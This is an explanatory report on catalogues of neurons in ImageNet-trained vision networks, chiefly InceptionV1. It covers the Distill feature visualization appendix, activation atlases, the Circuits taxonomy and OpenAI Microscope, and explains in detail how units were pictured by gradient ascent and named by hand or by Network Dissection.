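# Catalogues of visual neurons in ImageNet-trained networks

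## What were the neuron catalogues, and which networks did they describe?

A neuron catalogue documents the internal detectors, or neurons, of one trained neural network. It includes a picture of what makes each neuron respond, and some catalogues also sort the neurons into groups with names such as "curves" or "fur". Between 2013 and 2021, researchers made several catalogues for networks that classify photographs. The fullest ones describe InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014. Most of them appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal that published interactive diagrams alongside its text.

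Engineers choose how many detectors such a network has and how they connect, but not what each one detects. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network labels most photographs correctly. People therefore have to examine the trained network to find out what each detector responds to.

### The photographs and the network

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs. The networks in the catalogues mostly learned from the part used for a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It has about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Around 120 of the labels are dog breeds, with separate classes for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, while very few name people, although many of the pictures contain them. The choice of labels affects which detectors appear in a catalogue, because training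 preserves detectors that help to separate the classes. Detectors for fur and snouts, for example, are very useful for telling one terrier from another.

InceptionV1 won the competition's classification task in 2014. Its basic part is the unit, which the sources usually call a neuron. A unit has a small grid of weights for every channel of the layer before it. At each position in the image it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights, adds the products and a constant, and puts out the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For unit $k$ at position $(x, y)$:

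$$h_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)\, g_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $g_c$ is channel $c$ of the previous layer, $w_{k,c}$ is the unit's grid of weights for that channel, and $b_k$ is the constant. In the first layer the channels are red, green and blue and the grid is 7 pixels by 7, so a unit has 147 weights plus the constant. The same weights apply at every position (this is what "convolutional" means), so one unit produces a whole map of responses, high where its pattern occurs and low or zero elsewhere. Some authors use "neuron" to mean the detector at one position, and others use it to mean the detector at all positions. In this report, "unit" means the detector at all positions, and a label such as "mixed4e:55" means unit 55 of layer mixed4e.

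A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can influence it at one position. In the first layer, this is the 7-pixel grid. A unit in a later layer has a wider field because it takes input from a neighbourhood of earlier outputs, each with its own receptive field. Between some layers, pooling steps keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and reduce the number of positions, which makes the fields widen faster. The widths below are calculated from the sizes and spacing of the filters, for the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels.

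| Layer | Units | Positions per unit | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28 × 28 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28 × 28 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 508 | 14 × 14 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 512 | 14 × 14 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 512 | 14 × 14 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 528 | 14 × 14 | 363 |
| mixed4e | 832 | 14 × 14 | 427 |
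| mixed5a | 832 | 7 × 7 | 587 |
| mixed5b | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | 715 |

From mixed4b onwards, the receptive field is wider than the image, so a unit near the centre can in principle draw on the whole image. In practice, the middle of the field affects the unit much more than the edges do. A unit in conv2d0 receives input from only a tiny patch of the image, so it could not be trained to detect dogs.

The "mixed" layers are named for their four parallel branches: 1×1 filters, 3×3 filters, 5×5 filters, and a pooling step followed by more 1×1 filters. In mixed3a these branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 units, which the network stacks into one layer of 256. Narrow "bottleneck" layers before the larger filters reduce computation. After mixed5b, the network averages each unit's map into a single number, and a final linear layer turns the 1,024 numbers into class scores.

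The units in the table add up to 5,804. Researchers who worked on InceptionV1 in 2020 described it as having around 10,000 neurons, which presumably includes the bottlenecks and two side classifiers that the designers attached midway through the network to help with training. Copies of the network also differ slightly. For instance, mixed4a has 512 units in the original design but 508 in the copy used for the Distill catalogues.

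### From samples to full coverage

Earlier work described a different network. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and in 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University examined a closely related network. They randomly selected units from the layers after the first, found the nine image patches to which each unit responded most strongly, and ran the response backwards through the network to show which pixels in the patch had caused it. Their figures became famous but covered only a small sample of the units in each layer.

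In 2015 Jason Yosinski and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program that ran an AlexNet-style network on live webcam video. Anyone who installed it could pick any unit and watch its activation map change as objects moved in front of the camera, alongside stored photographs and synthetic images that strongly activated the unit. The program did not name or group the units, or collect what users learned about them.

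The first full treatment of InceptionV1 came two years later, when Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, then at Google, published *Feature Visualization* (2017) in Distill. The article describes a method of the same name, in which a program adjusts an image until a chosen unit responds strongly to it. Its appendix applies the method to every unit in the nine layers from mixed3a to mixed5b, which is 5,484 units by the counts above. Each layer has a page of thumbnails, and each thumbnail links to an entry for one unit. The entry shows images optimized for the unit at a single position and across all positions, a set of images deliberately varied to show different things the unit responds to, and dataset examples, which are real photographs that excite it. Short remarks introduce the layers and recommend starting with mixed4c. The appendix leaves out the three conv2d layers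 and, apart from a few captions, does not name the units.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah and a larger group, followed in 2018. It is a catalogue only in a loose sense, because the reader starts with an image and looks up the units that respond to it. For a chosen spot in a photograph, the paper's interface listed the InceptionV1 units that responded, showed each as a small picture instead of a number, and estimated how much each one pushed the network towards a label such as "Labrador retriever".

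Some of the same researchers next moved from single units to combinations of units. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI described an activation atlas of InceptionV1. They ran one million ImageNet training photographs through the network and, for each photograph, recorded how strongly every unit in a layer responded at one random position. That gave a million lists of numbers, each perhaps 512 entries long. A dimension-reduction program placed the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and made one synthetic image for each average. Each entry in the atlas therefore shows a typical combination of units, labelled with the class it most supports. In the atlas of the layer mixed4c, animal heads fill one corner and gradually give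 way to fur, then legs, then the ground under the legs, then beaches and open water.

Carter and colleagues justified the change by comparing units to letters and common combinations of units to words. The 26 letters are a basis for English, but words are a better guide to what English can express. (Google Research's announcement of the atlas confusingly described the atlas itself as an alphabet.) Unlike a list of units, which is complete by construction, the atlas contains only what turned up in the million photographs, and a different sample of images would give a different atlas. It also shows averages, so a rare combination may not be visible once it is averaged with similar ones.

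### The taxonomy and Microscope

In March 2020 Olah, by then at OpenAI, and his team there began a series of Distill articles called Circuits. A circuit is a set of units in successive layers together with the weights that connect them. The series ran until April 2021, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, its successor on language models. One of the first Circuits articles was a taxonomy of all 1,056 units in the first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. It was the first of the catalogues to sort every unit in several consecutive layers into families, which are groups of units that detect variations of one thing, such as the same curve in a dozen orientations.

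The taxonomy lists each unit with its family and a picture. The team compared the picture to a variable name in a computer program, since it is easier to remember than an index but isn't meant to describe everything the unit does. Clicking on the picture shows the weights between the unit and the 50 most strongly connected units in the layer before it and the 50 in the layer after. Earlier catalogues had only shown what excites a unit. The weights also let readers check how the network produces the unit's response and where that response goes next, even for units that the article never discusses.

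The team acknowledged that the work was uneven. It grew out of Olah's private project of spending at least a little time thinking about each neuron in InceptionV1. Some units later received whole articles, while many others had received only a few minutes' thought. The families were ad hoc, and the team suspected that some were real but regarded many others as convenient groupings. They chose the early layers partly because these are easier to study, with fewer units and few layers between them and the pixels. The taxonomy covers 18 per cent of the units in the table. The 2017 appendix has pictures of the remaining 4,748, from mixed4a on, but does not sort them in a comparable way.

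OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020, announcing it as a website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in a set of well-known vision models. Each unit had a page with its own address. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Microscope* (2020), the material for each model included feature visualizations, images that made the neurons fire strongly, and plots of how units responded to families of artificial images. The collection held millions of images, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020) reported, and its models included AlexNet, InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet, a later and much deeper design.

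OpenAI's announcement of Microscope gives the number of models at launch as eight in its opening sentence and nine further down, with no list to settle the count. InfoQ reported eight and VentureBeat nine. The discrepancy may come partly from what counts as a separate model, since one architecture can appear more than once with different training. The Next Web (2020) mentions an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, so Microscope was not limited to ImageNet networks. The same article quotes OpenAI as saying that the models had hundreds of thousands of neurons in total. No one had sorted those neurons into families, and doing so by hand seems impractical at that scale.

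### The case for natural history

Studying thousands of neurons one at a time is slow work that machine learning seldom rewards. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defended it in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Circuits series, by comparing it to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665) showed readers fine structures, including cells, that nobody had known to ask about. They argued that such discoveries change what a science studies, so that cell biology is a different field from zoology rather than a more careful version of it. Pictures of neurons in artificial networks looked to them like a similar first glimpse. Most work on interpretability (the attempt to understand how trained networks produce their outputs) sought a simple explanation for the behaviour of a whole network. They proposed to investigate individual neurons, and even individual weights, and to see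 what thousands of hours of this work would reveal.

The essay presents its argument as a bet. Intriguing shapes seen through a new instrument may be cells or smudges on the lens, and histories of science mostly record the cells. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the field was divided, with some researchers taking meaningful neurons almost for granted and others thinking that past examples had been mistakes. They still made three strong claims: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modeled these on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology. The essay mentions the third, that cells form much as crystals do, because it was badly wrong.

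In the first claim, a direction means a weighted combination of the units in a layer, of which a single unit is the simplest case. A catalogue with one entry per unit therefore assumes that the interesting directions mostly coincide with single units, which the claim itself does not assume. Olah and colleagues thought that they usually did, but allowed for other cases.

The team justified their taxonomy by analogy with the periodic table. According to a well-known story, Dmitri Mendeleev discovered the table by writing each element's properties on a card and rearranging the cards. The team conceded that some historians doubt this story, but the lesson they drew doesn't depend on it. They argued that sorting things can be useful before anyone has a theory of why they sort that way. Biologists, for example, classified species long before genetics and evolution explained the classification.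 This argument is more modest than the one from microscopy, and better, because it requires only the observation that units seem to fall into families, without any claim about what the families are. But many classifications in the history of science led to no further discoveries. Mendeleev's table gained its reputation when chemists found the elements he had predicted for its gaps, and in 2020 the neuron families had no comparable record of successful predictions. The team left open whether there is a "periodic table" of low-level visual features or just a scheme that people find convenient.

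OpenAI gave practical reasons for building Microscope. Anyone could generate the pictures with free software, but each unit took minutes, and a whole network could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. With the pictures made in advance, a researcher could browse them in seconds. OpenAI credited this speed with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, units that respond to a boundary between fine texture and smoothness, which nobody had thought to look for. Microscope also gave each unit a fixed address, which made claims easier to check. In OpenAI's example, someone claims that mixed4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, mixed4b:373, and a window detector, mixed4b:237. A colleague can open those three pages and dispute the claim. Without the pages, the two might not be discussing the same network, and OpenAI joked about five versions of InceptionV1 being in circulation.

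That case does not depend on the analogies. Even someone who thinks single neurons mean nothing has to look at particular neurons to show it. Full coverage also guards against a weakness of the early work, in which authors printed the units they found most striking and readers could not tell how typical those were.

### What still opens in 2026

Distill stopped publishing in 2021, but its articles are still online, including the most important catalogues for InceptionV1, which are the 2017 appendix, the activation atlas and the 2020 taxonomy. The taxonomy's family assignments can also be downloaded as one data file per layer.

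It is uncertain whether the Microscope website still works, so researchers may not be able to find its page for a particular unit. OpenAI does not appear to have published any notice of closing the site. Its announcement of Microscope is still online, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) cites that announcement. When Microscope launched, Analytics India Magazine quoted a statement on the website that its main value was in "persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparison.

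There is now a substitute for the InceptionV1 part of OpenAI's collection. In 2026 Akanksha Devkar put an unofficial "Inception V1 Microscope" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which listed it as running in August of that year. It covers 5,804 neurons, exactly the total for the twelve layers in the table, so it includes the three conv2d layers that the 2017 appendix left out. Each entry shows one optimized image and the ten ImageNet photographs that produced the strongest response, in order, both whole and cropped to the region responsible. The underlying dataset has about 63,800 rows, consistent with eleven pictures per neuron. The site doesn't name the neurons or group them into families, and it presents its pictures as evidence about a neuron rather than as a definitive label. Youngjin Shin's *Feature Visualization* playground covers fewer InceptionV1 neurons, just over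 1,500. Neither site covers AlexNet, ResNet or the other networks in OpenAI's collection.

Readers can also regenerate the pictures. Microscope's images came from Lucid, an open-source library that OpenAI helped to maintain. The sample code in KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) needs only a few lines to load InceptionV1 and draw a unit, mixed4a:476. One line checks that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, is version 1, which version 2 had replaced in 2019. Anyone making the pictures today therefore needs to set up an obsolete environment or use Lucent, an unofficial version of Lucid for the rival system PyTorch.

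Newer research on InceptionV1 has identified features that none of these sites list. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* studies features that a second, smaller network learns to pick out as directions in a layer's activity. Its conclusion describes dashboards displaying all of these features at once as an important future step.

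## How did a unit get its picture and its name?

In the InceptionV1 catalogues, a unit's entry usually pairs synthetic images with dataset examples. If the unit has a name, a researcher usually chose it after comparing these pictures. A group at MIT wrote a program that names units by checking where in a photograph a unit responds and what people have labelled there.

### Drawing an image for one unit

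*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) traces the synthetic picture to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan. He suggested searching, among all inputs of a fixed overall size, for the one that gives a unit its largest output. On a network trained on handwritten digits, the search produced lines and curves for early units and whole digits for late ones.

During training, a program adjusts the weights and leaves the photographs alone. Feature visualization reverses this: the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the image. It calculates how the unit's response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats. This procedure is gradient ascent. For an image $I$, a step size $\eta$ and an objective $J$, which is the quantity to increase, one step is:

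$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\nabla_I J(I)$$

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe several objectives in *Feature Visualization*, two of which matter for the catalogues. The neuron objective is the unit's response at one position $(x_0, y_0)$. The channel objective is its average response over all positions:

$$J_{\text{neuron}}(I) = h_k(x_0, y_0) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{channel}}(I) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} h_k(x,y)$$

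Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the unit's response map, which is 14 by 14 in mixed4a. The two objectives give different pictures of the same unit. According to Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the neuron objective should produce one instance of the pattern, by default in the centre, while the channel objective should repeat it across the image, because the same detector applies at every position.

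Most of the article's pictures use the channel objective. The appendix includes a warning that its mixed3a pictures show a tiling of small receptive fields. The objective causes this repetition, so a picture full of snouts is not evidence that the unit prefers several snouts to one.

The program usually works with the unit's value before the network replaces negative values with zero. After that step, a unit whose output is zero on the starting image would stay at zero under any tiny change to the pixels, so the program could not determine how to change them. With the earlier value, the program can also do the reverse and draw an image that pushes the unit as far below zero as possible.

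The starting image is random noise. In the simplest version, Lucent draws the starting values from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the image is almost blank. The Distill article shows a pattern developing out of the noise for mixed4a:11 at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048.

### Why the plain method produces noise

If the program does only what the formula describes, the unit responds very strongly, but the image is mostly fine, meaningless speckle. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared it to an optical illusion for the network. With enough steps, some of what the unit actually detects also appears, but the speckle dominates. Carefully tuning the step size does not remove the speckle.

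They related these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Both arise because the network accepts any grid of pixel values but was trained only on photographs. Nothing in training prevented a fur detector from also responding to an odd arrangement of dots, because no photograph contained that arrangement.

*Feature Visualization* says the cause is not fully understood, but identifies an important contributor in layers that apply pooling or move their filters across the image more than one position at a time. When the program works backwards through such a layer to compute the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the unit, neighbouring pixels receive unequal shares. In the first layer of InceptionV1, for example, the filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so the pixels along any row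 alternate between belonging to four filter placements and belonging to three. In two dimensions, a pixel belongs to 16, 12 or 9 placements, depending on its position in the grid. The gradient therefore contains a faint checkerboard regardless of what the unit responds to, and later layers add coarser ones. Over thousands of steps along this gradient, the pattern can build up in the image.

### Three remedies

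The most direct remedy is to penalize fine detail. The program can subtract a charge for differences between neighbouring pixels, which is called total variation:

$$J(I) - \lambda \sum_{x,y}\big(|I(x{+}1,y)-I(x,y)| + |I(x,y{+}1)-I(x,y)|\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect, because blurring weakens rapid changes more than gradual ones. Both methods also weaken real edges, because those are rapid changes too. This is a serious drawback when the unit detects edges or fine texture. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, helps a little.

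A second remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, then adjust it to raise the unit's response to the altered version. Speckle depends on exact alignment between the pixels and the network's grid, so a shift of one pixel can spoil it but leaves a feature such as a snout intact. Even small transformations work well, especially when combined with another control on fine detail.

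The transformations lower the unit's response, sometimes by a lot. For mixed4a:476, the score after 512 steps in Lucid is about 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a stronger mixture of shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The highest-scoring run has no protection against noise, so researchers can't pick the best picture by its score. In practice they pick settings whose results look sensible to them. A catalogue picture therefore shows what excites a unit among images that people find readable, and other images may excite it more.

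The third remedy changes how the program stores the image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so adjusting each pixel separately is an awkward way to make something that looks like a photograph. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow ones that span the picture to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs the slow waves are much stronger. The program keeps one adjustable number $z_f$ for each wave $f$ and multiplies it by a fixed scale $s_f$, larger for the slow waves, before converting the result to pixels:

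$$I = C\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(s_f\, z_f\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels. The same change in $z_f$ now alters a slow wave more than a fast one, so broad shapes form early and speckle builds up slowly. The matrix $C$ does something similar for colour. Red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs. The researchers measured this correlation in the training set and used it to give the program three colour dimensions that vary independently.

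The decorrelated representation changes the route ascent takes but not the set of possible images, so it is unclear whether it counts as a restriction. *Feature Visualization* leaves the question open. Ordinary ascent keeps improving with more steps, which suggests that it might eventually reach the same images, but the new representation reduces speckle even when every other control is off, which suggests that it leads to different ones. The new representation is clearly faster. For mixed4a:2, 512 steps in Lucid reach a score of about 809 when the program adjusts pixels directly and 1,191 in the decorrelated representation.

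A stronger remedy, which the catalogues mostly avoided, is to make the picture with a second network trained to generate realistic photographs. The program searches for settings of this generator that excite the unit. These pictures are the most lifelike, but it is hard to tell whether a detail, such as grass under a dog, comes from the unit or from the photographs of dogs used to train the generator.

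### The published recipe

Unless a caption stated otherwise, the pictures in the article came from 2,560 steps in the decorrelated Fourier representation. The steps used Adam, a widely used optimization method that adapts the step size for each variable to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program transformed the image as follows, in this order:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels, so that the edges of the picture do not cause artifacts.
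2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Cut off the border.

These ranges are small enough that the recipe can still distinguish units that prefer different orientations. A rotation of 5 degrees, for example, does not turn a vertical edge into a diagonal one. Rotations of 90 degrees would make the members of a curve family hard to tell apart.

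### Several pictures of the same unit

A single picture can mislead even when it is free of noise, because ascent finds one strong example and a unit may respond to several things that look different. A dog detector, for instance, should respond to both a close-up of a dog's face and a whole dog in profile. Earlier researchers had looked for this variety by clustering the network's responses to photographs and generating an image for each cluster, or by starting the ascent from several photographs.

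Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a simpler method. They optimized several images together and added a term to the objective that rewards them for differing from one another. They borrowed the measure of difference from artistic style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. For each image $a$, the program calculates a Gram matrix $G_a$ from the responses of all the units in a layer. The entry for units $i$ and $j$ is:

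$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\, h_j(x,y)$$

It is large if the two units respond strongly at the same positions. The diversity term then compares the matrices of every pair of images:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

The symbol vec writes out the matrix as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. The minus sign penalizes similarity.

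The term rewards images that contain different combinations of patterns, and it ignores where in the image they occur. Suppose a layer has two units and two positions. In image A, the first unit responds with strength 1 on the left and the second with strength 1 on the right. In image B, they swap sides. Both images have the Gram matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, so their cosine is 1 and the term does not reward the rearrangement. In image C, both units respond on the left and neither on the right. Its matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, and its cosine with A is $2/(\sqrt{2}\times 2)$, or about 0.71. The ordinary objective still applies to each image, so each one should also excite the chosen unit.

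For mixed4a:97 this produced four different curvy patterns, and for mixed5a:9 it produced several kinds of ball. But the article acknowledges that the pressure to differ can introduce things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, and can divide the possibilities unnaturally. The pictures for mixed5a:9, for example, do not separate soccer balls from golf balls and tennis balls as cleanly as a person sorting photographs would.

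### What the photographs add

Dataset examples need no optimization. The researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, records how strongly the unit responds to each, and keeps the ones with the strongest responses, often cropped to the area that caused the response. Because these are real images, they have no speckle to suppress, and the unit clearly responds to such things in ordinary use.

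A unit's top photographs can be ambiguous because objects in photographs often appear together. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a unit whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. The photographs alone cannot show whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or the combination. Synthetic pictures help because nothing pushes the program to draw a ball unless the ball raises the response. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with four mixed4a units. The photographs suggest baseballs for unit 6, animal faces for unit 240, clouds for unit 453 and buildings for unit 492. The synthetic pictures suggest stripes, snouts, fluffiness and sky, respectively.

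The other weakness is that the strongest few examples are a tiny and unusual sample. InceptionV1 computes each mixed4a unit at 196 positions, so the 1.2 million training photographs give about 235 million responses per unit, and a display of nine photographs shows only the extreme end. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), the paper behind the Deep Visualization Toolbox, reports a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of its AlexNet-style network whose top nine photographs all show human faces. When the researchers tried other images, the unit also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Anyone naming it from the nine photographs would have called it a human face detector. Another unit in the same paper responds to flowers, although none of its top nine photographs contains one.

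Sampling the whole range of responses reduces this problem. For mixed4a:492, the Distill article shows photographs with the strongest, slightly positive, slightly negative and lowest responses, alongside images optimized for both extremes. Most catalogue entries show only the top of the range, so they are better evidence of what activates a unit most strongly than of what it does when it responds weakly, which most units do much more often.

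### The fur unit and the spoon

The article's entry for unit mixed4a:143 uses all three kinds of picture. The simple picture, made without the diversity term, shows a pair of eyes and edges that curve downward. Someone who saw only this picture would probably conclude that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. Such a detector is possible in principle at this depth, because a dog's head fits easily into the receptive field of a mixed4a unit.

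The diverse pictures undermine the conclusion. Some have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward. All of them share the texture, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert revised their expectation to something like fur. The pictures without eyes still excite the unit, which shows that it does not need eyes. A picture with eyes proves little, because the diversity term sometimes adds them for no good reason.

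They then treated "fur" as a prediction and checked it against the dataset examples, which mostly fit. One of the photographs shows a spoon whose texture and colour are close enough to dog fur for the unit to respond.

The spoon supports the revised reading over the first one, since a detector for the tops of dogs' heads shouldn't respond to a spoon. It also shows that "fur" is only approximately right, because the unit responds to some mixture of texture and colour that fur usually has and this spoon shares. "Fur" is a good name for the unit because ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, and the mixture nearly always is fur in its images. The name might be much worse for a collection of kitchen photographs. The entry doesn't show how much the colour matters. Photographs of black dogs and white dogs, and the same photographs in grey, would help to answer that.

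### Names that people wrote

In the Distill catalogues, the researchers chose names more or less by looking at pictures, guessing, and checking the guess. A person can notice something that no one has a label for, as with the high-low frequency detectors, or combine hints from several pictures, as with the fur unit. The risk is that the same person makes the guess and judges whether the photographs confirm it.

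The MIT group had a more formal procedure for naming units by hand, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe for AlexNet in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Three people independently looked at the image patches that most excited a unit, wrote a short phrase for it and rated their confidence. The unit's description was the most common phrase if they agreed, and otherwise the phrase with the highest confidence. Other raters then saw the description with the patches and judged whether it was valid. If these raters rejected the description, the researchers counted the unit as uninterpretable.

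In an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes, 882 of the 1,376 units in the five convolutional layers passed this test, or 64 per cent. The share was lowest in the second layer, at 49 per cent, and highest in the fifth, at 76 per cent. The procedure allowed "no valid name" as an answer, and about a third of the units received it. The figure does not transfer directly to InceptionV1, which is a different network, but a catalogue that gives every unit a place may also include units with no valid name.

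### Names that a program assigned

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a procedure that needs people only once, to label a set of photographs. A program can then name the units of any convolutional network.

The group built the set, called Broden, from five existing collections. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures, and hundreds of objects and scenes. For most concepts, people had marked the exact pixels that show the concept, such as a dog or a sofa. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

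The program treats each unit as if its job were to mark the pixels of some concept, and it measures how well the unit does that job. For unit $k$ it works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's responses at all positions.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of these responses exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map of responses to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between positions, and keep the region at or above the threshold. This region is the unit's mask, $M_k$.
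4. Compare the mask with the labelled region $L_c$ for every concept $c$.

In a layer with 14 by 14 positions, 60,000 images give about 11.8 million responses per unit, of which about 59,000 exceed the threshold. The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

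The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same type as $c$. The score is 1 if the unit marks exactly the pixels of the concept and 0 if it marks none of them. The program counts the unit as a detector for the concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, it reports only the one with the highest score.

Suppose that a unit produces the following masks on three small photographs, two of which contain a dog:

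| Photograph | Pixels in the mask | Dog pixels | Shared | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The IoU for "dog" is 200/2,000, or 0.10, so the unit easily qualifies as a dog detector. But half of its mask lies outside the dogs, it covers only 11 per cent of the dog pixels, and it misses the third photograph. If the first mask had shared only 80 pixels with the dog, the score would have been 80/2,120, or about 0.038, and the unit would have narrowly failed to qualify.

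The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore lenient. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which was their main interest. In a catalogue, where each unit's name matters, the score is more informative than whether it passes the cut-off. Units on the project page for *Network Dissection* score between about 0.09 and 0.29, and *Learned Features* shows a dog unit from an InceptionV1 network at 0.203. Even these selected examples score far below 1, partly because the activation threshold keeps each mask small.

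The small mask also makes it nearly impossible for a unit to get some colour names. Broden labels the colour of every pixel, and the mask covers about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, its score cannot exceed 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if the whole mask lies on that colour. A perfect detector for a very common colour could therefore fail to be named after it.

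The researchers tested the automatic names on the scene-trained AlexNet, using the units that already had valid descriptions from people. Raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether or not a phrase described most of them. They did not know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase.

| Layer | Units with a valid hand-written name | Hand-written names accepted | Automatic names accepted |
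|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic names do worst in the first layer, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited vocabulary of colours and textures. People also agreed most in the last layer, where units detect objects and parts. Both columns probably make the names look more accurate than they are, because the test used only units that people could name and only the images that activated those units most.

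Some rejected names were defensible. Zhou and colleagues report a unit that people called "windows" and the program called "chequered", and another that people called "horizontal lines" and the program called "crosswalk". People named the object in the first case and the pattern in the second, while the program did the reverse. This is the same ambiguity as between baseballs and stripes. Overlap with labelled pixels does not resolve it, because a line detector will score well on "crosswalk" if crosswalks supply most of the horizontal lines in the labelled photographs.

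The program also cannot assign a name that Broden lacks. According to *Learned Features*, 193 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG, another ImageNet classifier, matched no concept. Some of them may detect something coherent that Broden had no label for. In the same layer, 91 units qualified as dog detectors. Broden discards distinctions such as "left" and "top" when it merges labels, so the program could not distinguish a unit for left-facing dog heads from one for right-facing heads. A hand-made catalogue can record such differences, and its families depend on them.

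The network does not use a unit's values below zero. *Learned Features* shows that mixed4d:484 has its highest value for wheels and a strongly negative one for something with eyes. Later layers receive only a zero for the eyes, so they cannot use this unit to distinguish them from a blank wall. The negative picture is still evidence about the unit's weights, some of which must count against eye-like patterns.

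Bau's group revised the method in 2020. Feucht and Bau describe a version that keeps the top 1 per cent of responses instead of the top 0.5 per cent and uses a second network to mark the concepts in each image. The second network lets researchers use photographs that nobody has labelled by hand, but its mistakes in recognizing concepts can end up in the names.

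## Which families were found in the early layers?

Most units in the first layer of InceptionV1 respond to edges or contrasting colours. By the fifth layer, mixed3b, there are units for eyes, parted fur and very small heads. The 2020 taxonomy sorts all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families. The researchers used the weights as well as the pictures and photographs, so they could work out how some of the units compute their responses.

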